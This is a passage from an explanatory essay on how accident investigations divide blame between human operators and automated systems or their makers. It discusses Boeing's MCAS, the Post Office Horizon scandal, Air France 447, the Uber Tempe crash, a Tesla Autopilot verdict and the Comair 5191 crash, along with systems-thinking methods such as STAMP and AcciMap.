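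The earlier Lion Air flight is evidence that a crew could recover, but weaker evidence that Boeing could rely on every crew to do so. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. In 2019 the American NTSB found that Boeing had not properly considered how pilots would respond when the same fault also set off several other alerts. Congressional investigators later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Airline pilots did not know about the assumption or the test result, and most of them had never heard of MCAS before the first crash.

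*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that Boeing curtailed safety work on MCAS because of business pressure. It reports that Boeing offered regulators the system's successful use on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in key ways that pilots did not learn about. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. The pilots in both crashes had died and could not defend themselves. Their position resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control.

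### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that kept its branches' accounts. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

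Often no money was missing. Errors in Horizon could create a shortfall on the screen when the cash in the safe was correct. A sub-postmaster could count the cash again and check the receipts, but could not look inside the system as Fujitsu's staff could. Fujitsu's staff also kept records of known faults.

The law made this imbalance worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed this requirement just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Without the presumption, lawyers would have to prove the reliability of every till and telephone exchange, and few trials would finish. But it works badly when the evidence of a fault is in the files of the prosecutor or its supplier, because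 a sub-postmaster who didn't know which faults Fujitsu had recorded could hardly ask for the right documents.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once. When ministers proposed the law, they accepted that it might clear some people who had taken money. But the Post Office's evidence had been so unreliable that courts had no quick way to identify them.

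A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) covers the scandal's "disastrous" human impact and the compensation that followed. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims* reports Williams's finding that senior Post Office employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

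The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised in a statement and admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). In a later Post Office message, *We apologise unreservedly*, he said that 9,100 people had so far received more than £1.2 billion in compensation. Holding the accusers to account is taking longer. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the inquiry's findings could not be published before September 2026, and that the police would not recommend charges until they had read them.

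### The interest of whoever holds the evidence

An operator's actions tend to leave a plain record, such as a button press in a log or a figure a sub-postmaster typed in. Evidence about the design is usually in the files of the organisation that made or bought the system. That organisation often decides when outsiders see it, and it has reasons to prefer a finding of operator error. If the operator was at fault, other reactors of the same design can keep running, the airliner model can keep flying and earlier convictions can stand.

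People who sincerely believe their system is sound tend to explain its failures as misuse, and may not look for other causes. Meshkov seems to have reasoned this way about the RBMK. The Post Office made the same assumption about Horizon for years, although the inquiry's findings make it hard to believe that all its senior staff were sincere.

An organisation's interest in blaming operators makes its verdict less informative, but not necessarily false. Suppose that operators are mainly to blame for half of all accidents of some kind. A neutral investigator names the operator in 80 per cent of the accidents for which operators are mainly to blame and in 30 per cent of the others. When this investigator names the operator, the chance that the operator is mainly to blame rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A manufacturer names the operator in 95 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second,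 so its verdict raises the chance only to 53 per cent. That verdict is very weak evidence that the operator is mainly to blame, but it isn't evidence that the operator is innocent.

Self-interest does not fully explain why investigators blame operators, because investigators with nothing to gain often blame them too. INSAG had good reason to be wary of blaming the Chernobyl staff a second time, but it still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". It objected most strongly that the staff had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was clearly not in the planned condition. It also concluded that the arrangement of the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even if the rods had been better designed. The Shteynberg commission, which was much harder on the designers, still wrote that the staff's erroneous actions had initiated the accident.

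Investigators with no commercial stake in a technology also fault its operators. The Three Mile Island commission did so. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, most of which concerned the aircraft's design, certification and maintenance, but they also included the crew's handling of the emergency. Canada's Transportation Safety Board often names individuals too.

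None of these investigators was perfectly neutral. The Shteynberg commission worked for a regulator, which might gain if the designers took more of the blame, although its members also criticised the regulatory system. Findings that go against an investigator's own interests, such as the NTSB's criticism of Boeing, one of America's largest exporters, deserve more weight.

Institutional interest therefore explains what a verdict leaves out better than it explains why investigators name the operator. Both INSAG reports fault the operators. INSAG-7 adds that nobody had told them why their most serious violation was dangerous, and that the designers had known about the problem with the control rods for more than two years. Horizon is different because, once the evidence about the software came out, nothing remained of the accusation against most of the sub-postmasters.

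These cases are also famous because the first verdict changed. Few people write books about cases where a manufacturer correctly blamed an operator, so the famous cases can't show how often verdicts of operator error are wrong.

Outsiders can sometimes test a verdict by looking at what the organisation repairs. Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet engineers had drawn up changes to every RBMK. They planned to add fixed absorbers, raise the minimum margin from 15 to 30 and keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The Shteynberg commission remarked that these measures were inconsistent with blaming the staff entirely. Boeing likewise rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and limit how often it could act. Engineers may also improve parts that played no role in an accident, so a repair doesn't prove that the part was to blame. But it would be hard to explain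 why Soviet engineers changed the position of nearly every control rod if they thought only the operators had failed.

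## Why automation leaves a human to take the blame

The reactor staff at Chernobyl and the sub-postmasters lacked facts that other people had. Automation can put operators in a weak position even when nobody hides anything from them. A company that automates a job often keeps a person to watch the machine and step in if it fails. That person rarely practises the work, but is the nearest one to blame when something goes wrong.

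### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but designers make errors too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about how to support.

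The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again, and has to take control when something is already wrong.

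The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time for this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.

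People are bad at watching a machine, even though it seems easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth and concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the task "impossible", which is a little strong, since Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after the first half-hour but still caught most of them.

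She recommended regular practice, either at the real controls or in a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap. She thought the response had to be automatic when a failure can become dangerous within seconds. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. She also pointed out that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

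*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to training, procedures and design. Engineers use these measures to control the variability of human performance, but few of the measures would work if people did not adapt to circumstances.

Automation can make a plant safer while making its operators look worse. Suppose that operators at a manual plant face 1,000 problems a year. They mishandle 10 of the 990 easy ones and 2 of the 10 hard ones. The company then installs automation that handles every easy problem correctly, and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 4 of the 10 hard ones. Failures fall from 12 a year to 4, but all 4 are attributed to the operators, whose failure rate has risen from 1.2 per cent to 40 per cent.

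### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology's reputation. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

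Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers no longer kept the pilots from stalling the plane. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up instead. Both had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying by hand.

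The cockpit made it hard to recover. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. The plane should have been meeting the air at about 3 degrees and would stall at about 10. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

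French investigators found a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the crew's responses and training, and the way the aircraft presented information. American journalists concentrated on the pilots. In a story that Elish quotes, CNN reported only in the second half that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

She thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this. Under the American guidance she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. An autopilot that disconnects when it loses its airspeed readings therefore counts as working correctly. Regulators certify the software, but not whether the software and a startled crew can cope together. If they can't, only the pilot can be said to have "malfunctioned". American regulations also make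 the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

The argument explains how an autopilot can pass every test and still contribute to a crash, but it fits Flight 447 imperfectly. The guidance is for small aeroplanes, and Flight 447 was an Airbus A330, a large airliner. Equipment also malfunctioned when the tubes froze, and the French investigators put this at the start of the chain of events. Elish's evidence about the press is a few selected stories, so it can't show how often journalists single out pilots.

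Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who typed commands quickly could trigger a software fault, and the screen then indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to take more of the blame when an accident becomes famous immediately and when they could see that something was wrong.

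She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik take a similar view of Flight 447 in *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017). They worry that technical advances tempt people to build systems that their operators can't understand.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

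| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
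| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object.

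Uber's self-driving system held back the brakes because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When an emergency called for very hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, but it didn't alert the operator. If it then calculated that it couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limit, it would slow gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber was relying on a person to handle a failure that developed within seconds, which Bainbridge had warned against 35 years earlier.

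The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

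Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash.

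She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her lawyers later said, according to Fox News, that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber staff while the show played. The camera facing her recorded where she looked but not what was on the phone. If the lawyers were right, Uber's own messages helped distract her, but she still wasn't watching the road.

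### One probable cause and many contributing factors

The NTSB gave as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing factors at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails

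It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The probable cause describes the driver, Vasquez, looking at her phone, but only two of the 19 formal findings are about what she did wrong. Eleven concern Uber's technology and management, including its improvements after the crash. All six recommendations are for organisations.

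Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. They usually checked after someone reported a problem, yet they caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at a video of Vasquez.

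The second person would have helped even if they were no more careful than the first. If two people each look away 34 per cent of the time, independently, both are looking away at once about 12 per cent of the time. The real benefit might have been smaller, because the second person also had to look at a laptop. It could also have been larger, because few people would start a television show with a colleague in the next seat.

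Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote a separate statement that combines both explanations of the accident. He called people "notoriously poor monitors" and thought Vasquez had relaxed because she had completed the same route 73 times without trouble. He also repeated the claim that driver error is involved in more than 90 per cent of crashes, a claim his colleague Jennifer Homendy attacked two years later. He expected some readers to regard his criticism of Herzberg as "victim-blaming", and replied that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. In Tempe, unlike in the railway yards, the victim and the operator were different people, and the NTSB criticised both.

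### Whom the prosecutors charged

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the office recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The NTSB did not adopt its findings about Uber's safety culture until November 2019.

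Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was a felony that the court could later reduce to a misdemeanour.

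The prosecution fits Elish's idea better than the safety investigation does, because only the operator faced criminal punishment. The fit is still imperfect, since Elish's term describes people with limited control and Vasquez could have braked at any time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be a strong defence for someone who was watching the road and whose only warning was the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. It is weaker for Vasquez, whose job was to notice hazards before any alarm sounded.

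### How people divide blame between driver and car

Prosecutors and reporters might have treated Vasquez this way because of the specific evidence against her. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether people generally blame humans more than machines.

Awad and colleagues had participants read stories about a car that killed a pedestrian and rate how much each of its two drivers was to blame. The primary driver did the driving, and the secondary driver could override the first. The stories varied which driver was a person and which was a machine. In some, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver had made an error. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the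 secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made an error.

When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the person more, even if the machine had been driving and the person had only failed to correct it, as in Tempe. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts.

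These stories were short and told people exactly who had made an error. A real jury has to work that out from weeks of evidence, with lawyers arguing for each side, and may judge the machine differently.

In 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

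McGee admitted he had been careless but said he had expected the car to brake for obstacles. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Lawyers for the victims replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

On 1 August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

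Awad and colleagues might have predicted these percentages, since the larger share of the blame went to the person. But McGee was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road, so an unbiased jury could have reached the same split. The punitive damages are harder to reconcile with leniency towards the machine's maker. They brought Tesla's bill to about $243 million, nearly twice the total compensatory damages.

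### The supervisor who agreed to watch

Many people will feel that this explanation is too kind to Vasquez. Her job was largely to watch the road, and she didn't, despite having at least three weeks of training and knowing that Uber banned phones. Bainbridge's research can explain why attention drifts, but Vasquez chose to stream a television show.

This objection is largely right. People can be responsible only for what they are able to do, and nobody can watch an uneventful road with full attention for a whole shift. It would be unfair to blame an operator whose mind wandered for a few seconds in the third hour. But the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so fading attention during that trip can't explain why she started the show. Her 73 uneventful trips may explain why doing so felt safe. That makes her decision easier to understand,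 but she still chose to do it, and the same goes for McGee's decision to reach for his phone.

The objection doesn't apply to the pilots of Flight 447, who were trying to save the plane, and it doesn't clear the companies. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so a larger share for the driver means a smaller one for the manufacturer. Moral blame doesn't have to be divided this way. Vasquez and Uber could each be fully to blame, Vasquez for looking at her phone and Uber for depending on one unsupervised person after it had caught 18 others breaking the same rule.

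A company that accepts the objection too readily may also stop looking for better protection, because it can always blame the next operator who fails to watch. Kroll and colleagues complain that much current work on AI safety similarly passes responsibility to front-line developers and users. A person who has to approve every action of an AI agent has much the same job as Vasquez. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult moments.

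Uber kept human operators but changed their working conditions. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped its own system from holding back the brakes. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. That camera would have detected Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

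## Investigation methods that look beyond the operator

In Tempe, the NTSB examined Uber's management as well as Vasquez's phone use. Researchers have designed methods to make this kind of inquiry routine, even for investigators without the NTSB's resources. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 journal articles that applied one of the four best-known methods to accidents. Of these, 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used CAST and four used FRAM.

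### How the methods work

Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung published AcciMap, a method for mapping accidents, in 2000. An analyst gathers the available evidence, such as reports and interviews, and sorts the decisions, actions and conditions that contributed to the accident into six levels. From the top, these are government; regulators and industry associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; events and actions; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst then draws arrows from each item to the items it influenced.

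In an AcciMap of the tank overflow at the chemical works, the missing automatic cut-off would go at the bottom, the forgotten valve just above it, the cut to the night shift one level higher, and the directors' budget above that. Because AcciMap has no fixed list of failures, investigators can use it in any industry. But two analysts may describe the same problem in different words, which makes it hard to combine results from many accidents.

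The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts accident findings into a fixed list of categories. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation in 2001 from Reason's distinction between active and latent failures. It has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The original version divided these into 17 categories, and a later one has 19. Analysts assign each finding to a category and can then tally the findings across hundreds of accidents. An airline could use the tally to learn that poor supervision turns up far more often at one base than at the others. The categories do not extend beyond the organisation, so there is no obvious place for a regulator's approval of a bad plan.

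CAST is the accident-analysis form of STAMP, Leveson's general model of accidents. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control over a hazard, which can occur even if nothing breaks. A controller is anyone or anything responsible for keeping part of a system within safe limits, such as a pilot, a manager, a regulator or a piece of software. Controllers act on the information they have about the situation, and they need feedback to keep it accurate. Leveson wanted the model to give a "less subjective" understanding of accidents and to go beyond assigning blame.

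MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, sets out the procedure:

1. Name the hazard and the safety requirement that should have contained it.
2. Describe the physical events, including anything that broke.
3. Add the person or device directly in control.
4. Add further controllers as needed to explain the failings already found.
5. For each controller, record its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs and the circumstances that made those actions seem reasonable.

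The analyst ends up with a table for each controller and a diagram showing who controlled whom and where feedback was missing. The fourth step gives a rule for continuing the analysis but only a vague one for stopping, because almost any explanation raises another question.

### The crash of Comair 5191

Comair Flight 5191 was due to fly from Lexington, Kentucky, to Atlanta on the morning of 27 August 2006. An hour before sunrise, the controller told the crew to taxi to runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long. To get there, they had to cross the end of runway 26, which was 3,501 feet long, unlit and open only in daylight.

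The captain stopped at the line before runway 26, apparently believing he had reached runway 22. About 50 seconds later, with clearance to take off, he turned onto the short runway and handed control to the first officer, who remarked that it was "weird with no lights". According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*, the plane needed 3,744 feet to reach the speed for lifting its nose. It ran off the end of the runway, hit trees and caught fire. Of the 50 people on board, only the first officer survived.

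Nothing on the aircraft had failed when the crew of Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway. The NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191* gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use "available cues and aids" to work out where they were and to check that they were on the right runway. It listed as contributing factors the pilots' irrelevant conversation while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require controllers to give a specific clearance for every runway crossing. The chairman of the NTSB (2007) said that the accident "was caused by poor human performance".

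The crew had missed many cues that they were on runway 26 instead of runway 22. A sign and a painted number identified runway 26, and its markings were half as wide as those on runway 22. The pilots had set a marker on their heading display to 227 degrees, for runway 22, but the plane was pointing at about 266 degrees when they began the take-off. Two other airliners had found the right runway minutes earlier.

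### The same crash analysed with STAMP

Paul Nelson was a Comair pilot who did safety work for the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. In his master's thesis, *A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident* (2008), supervised by Sidney Dekker, he asked why the pilots had believed they were on runway 22 and examined eleven controllers, from the crew up to the FAA.

A week before the crash, construction closed part of the usual route, taxiway A. The new route included a sharp left turn across runway 26, but the airport still called it taxiway A because pilots knew the name. Officials had settled this at a June meeting that no pilot representative attended. They met after an FAA office rejected the earlier construction plan the day before the deadline for chart changes.

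The crew's chart showed the old layout. The chart company, Jeppesen, used software that alerted its staff to new data only if it arrived during weekday office hours. Nobody at Jeppesen knew this until the company investigated after the crash and found that it had missed changes at six other airports too.

The airport had also faxed Comair a notice about the closed taxiway, but Comair's dispatchers took their notices from a Jeppesen feed that left out local ones. The company relied on the airport's recorded broadcast for local notices, and the controller left this one out.

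Nelson thinks the view from the cockpit then misled the captain. At the line before runway 26, he would have seen darkness across the runway and a short row of red lights on construction barricades. These lights resembled the ones he would have expected at runway 22. The first officer had landed two nights earlier when many of the airport's lights were out, so a dark runway did not alarm him enough.

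Improved cockpit instruments had also removed a check. Pilots of older aircraft had to reset their heading indicator against the compass when they lined up for take-off, which incidentally confirmed that they were on the right runway. Newer indicators correct themselves, so many crews had stopped checking, and Comair had no procedure to replace the habit.

The controller was alone in the tower, handling radar traffic as well as aircraft on the ground. In the four minutes before the take-off, he had 28 radio exchanges about radar traffic and eight about aircraft on or near the ground. The FAA had told its managers, but only verbally, that these jobs needed two people. The tower's manager had asked repeatedly for more staff or overtime. He wrote that he kept one controller on the midnight shift to have "a fighting chance" of staying within his budget.

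Nelson's analysis is much more informative than the probable cause because it explains how several organisations could each assume that another had told the pilots about the taxiway. But the captain had died, so Nelson had to infer much of what the captain believed from the airport's layout and Nelson's own experience of flying there, and could not check those inferences with him.

### Where the two accounts disagree

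The FAA's *Findings* (2022) reproduces the NTSB's 28 findings, several of which conflict with Nelson's analysis.

| | NTSB | Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Route to runway 22 | The crew had adequate cues | Several other crews found the route confusing |
| Missing taxiway notice | Not a factor | Stopped the crew from learning that the route had changed |
| One controller in the tower | Impossible to say whether this contributed | Made him less able to notice the error |
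| What the controller was doing | An administrative task that could have waited | Radar work |
| Tiredness of the pilots | Not enough evidence to judge its effect | Affected both pilots |

Nelson's thesis never mentions the administrative task, which is a serious omission because the controller apparently had time to watch the take-off and chose to do something else. A second controller might still have helped, but the radar traffic alone doesn't explain why nobody was watching.

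Nelson has the better evidence about the route. According to the FAA's account, the crews of the two earlier flights had no difficulty, and the NTSB found no reports of navigation problems in the week after the changes. But Nelson cites interviews from the NTSB's investigation in which other pilots called the layout confusing, and he says that both earlier crews were momentarily confused. These accounts are partly compatible, because a crew can be briefly confused and still find the runway.

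The success of those two crews also doesn't prove the layout was harmless. If it misled one crew in 50, two crews in a row would still avoid the error 96 per cent of the time. The NTSB's stronger argument is that the pilots could have navigated by the signs and markings without knowing about the construction. That makes the error avoidable, but an accurate chart might still have made it less likely.

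Nelson's view of the pilots' tiredness comes from the union's submission, which used a computer model to rate the captain at 87 per cent of full effectiveness and the first officer at 89 per cent. The NTSB found that both had rested for longer than the rules required. It is reasonable to suspect tiredness at six in the morning, but the model can't show that tiredness caused a particular mistake.

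Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007) reports that Deborah Hersman, an NTSB board member, accepted the pilots' failure as the primary cause but wanted to add nine contributing factors. They included the tired controller, the short-staffed tower, the outdated charts and the missing notice. She thought that none of these weaknesses was "significant enough to eclipse the actions of the pilots", but that removing them might prevent another accident. Her colleagues had the same evidence and left these factors out. According to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007), the board voted only narrowly that the controller's actions were not a cause.

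Hersman's list overlaps heavily with Nelson's, so an investigator could find many of the same weaknesses without drawing a STAMP diagram. Nelson added more detail about how the weaknesses were connected and about the people who had missed a chance to correct them.

### What each account recommended

The NTSB's *Recommendations* include five new ones, all addressed to the FAA:

- require crews to confirm that they are at the right runway before crossing the line
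- require airlines to install moving maps or wrong-runway alarms in cockpits
- require clearer painted markings at airports that serve airlines
- forbid controllers to clear an aircraft for take-off before it has crossed every runway on its route
- tell controllers to avoid administrative tasks while they have moving aircraft to watch

The board also repeated two older recommendations about runway crossings. Earlier in the investigation, it had asked the FAA and the controllers' union to deal with controller fatigue. As in Tempe, the board named the operators in the probable cause but addressed its recommendations to organisations.

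Nelson gives no formal list, but his criticisms imply some of the same changes, including runway checks, better markings and more rest for controllers. He also wants pilots to help plan airport construction and to have a way to report confusion. He thinks the FAA should write its notices in plain language instead of abbreviations that date from the teletypes of the 1920s. These proposals might prevent other kinds of accident, but some of his advice is too broad to act on. For example, he says FAA managers need "a complete information feedback network", but doesn't specify who should report what to whom.

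The cockpit alarm, which Nelson does not suggest, may be the NTSB's most useful proposal. It could warn a crew that had the wrong chart, misread the lights and ignored the signs, no matter why each mistake happened.

A good recommendation may still not be put into practice. AviationPros' *NTSB Comair Report Tells Pilots to Double-Check Runways* reports that the NTSB had asked for similar runway checks in 1989, after a plane took off from the wrong runway in Houston. The FAA advised airlines to adopt the checks but did not require them, and the NTSB accepted this at the time. Comair had no such procedure in 2006.

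After the Lexington crash, the FAA required clearer markings at all such airports, a specific clearance for each runway crossing, and at least two controllers wherever one facility handles both tower and radar work. It also began distributing local notices through the national system. Nelson warned that this last change would give pilots many more coded notices to read before each flight, making the important ones harder to find.

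### What investigators look for

An investigator's method affects which causes they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, by Lundberg and colleagues, examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used what the researchers called complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine to produce the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisations and information. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes typically become the specific problems people try to fix.

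They studied manuals rather than investigators at work, so they could not measure how strong the effect is. An experienced investigator may ignore a manual or notice something it leaves out. The principle still agrees with what Rasmussen wrote about stop rules, and it applies just as much to methods that look beyond the operator. An analyst who fills in a box for each controller's mistaken beliefs will probably find at least one for every controller, as Nelson did for all eleven.

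Analysts using CAST also start from a charitable assumption, stated in the MIT slides as "nobody comes to work to do a bad job". This is a sensible protection against hindsight bias, and it was probably true of the Comair crew. It would be less helpful in a case like Vasquez's, because an analyst who has to explain why an action seemed reasonable may be slow to conclude that it was unreasonable.

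In the studies that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, analysts using these methods still identified more contributing factors at the levels closest to the accident (equipment, staff and operating processes) than at higher levels. Perhaps more goes wrong at the lower levels. But an analyst who works from an existing report can't map a boardroom decision that the original investigators never asked about, and Hulme and colleagues recommend better incident reporting systems.

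### Do different analysts reach the same answer?

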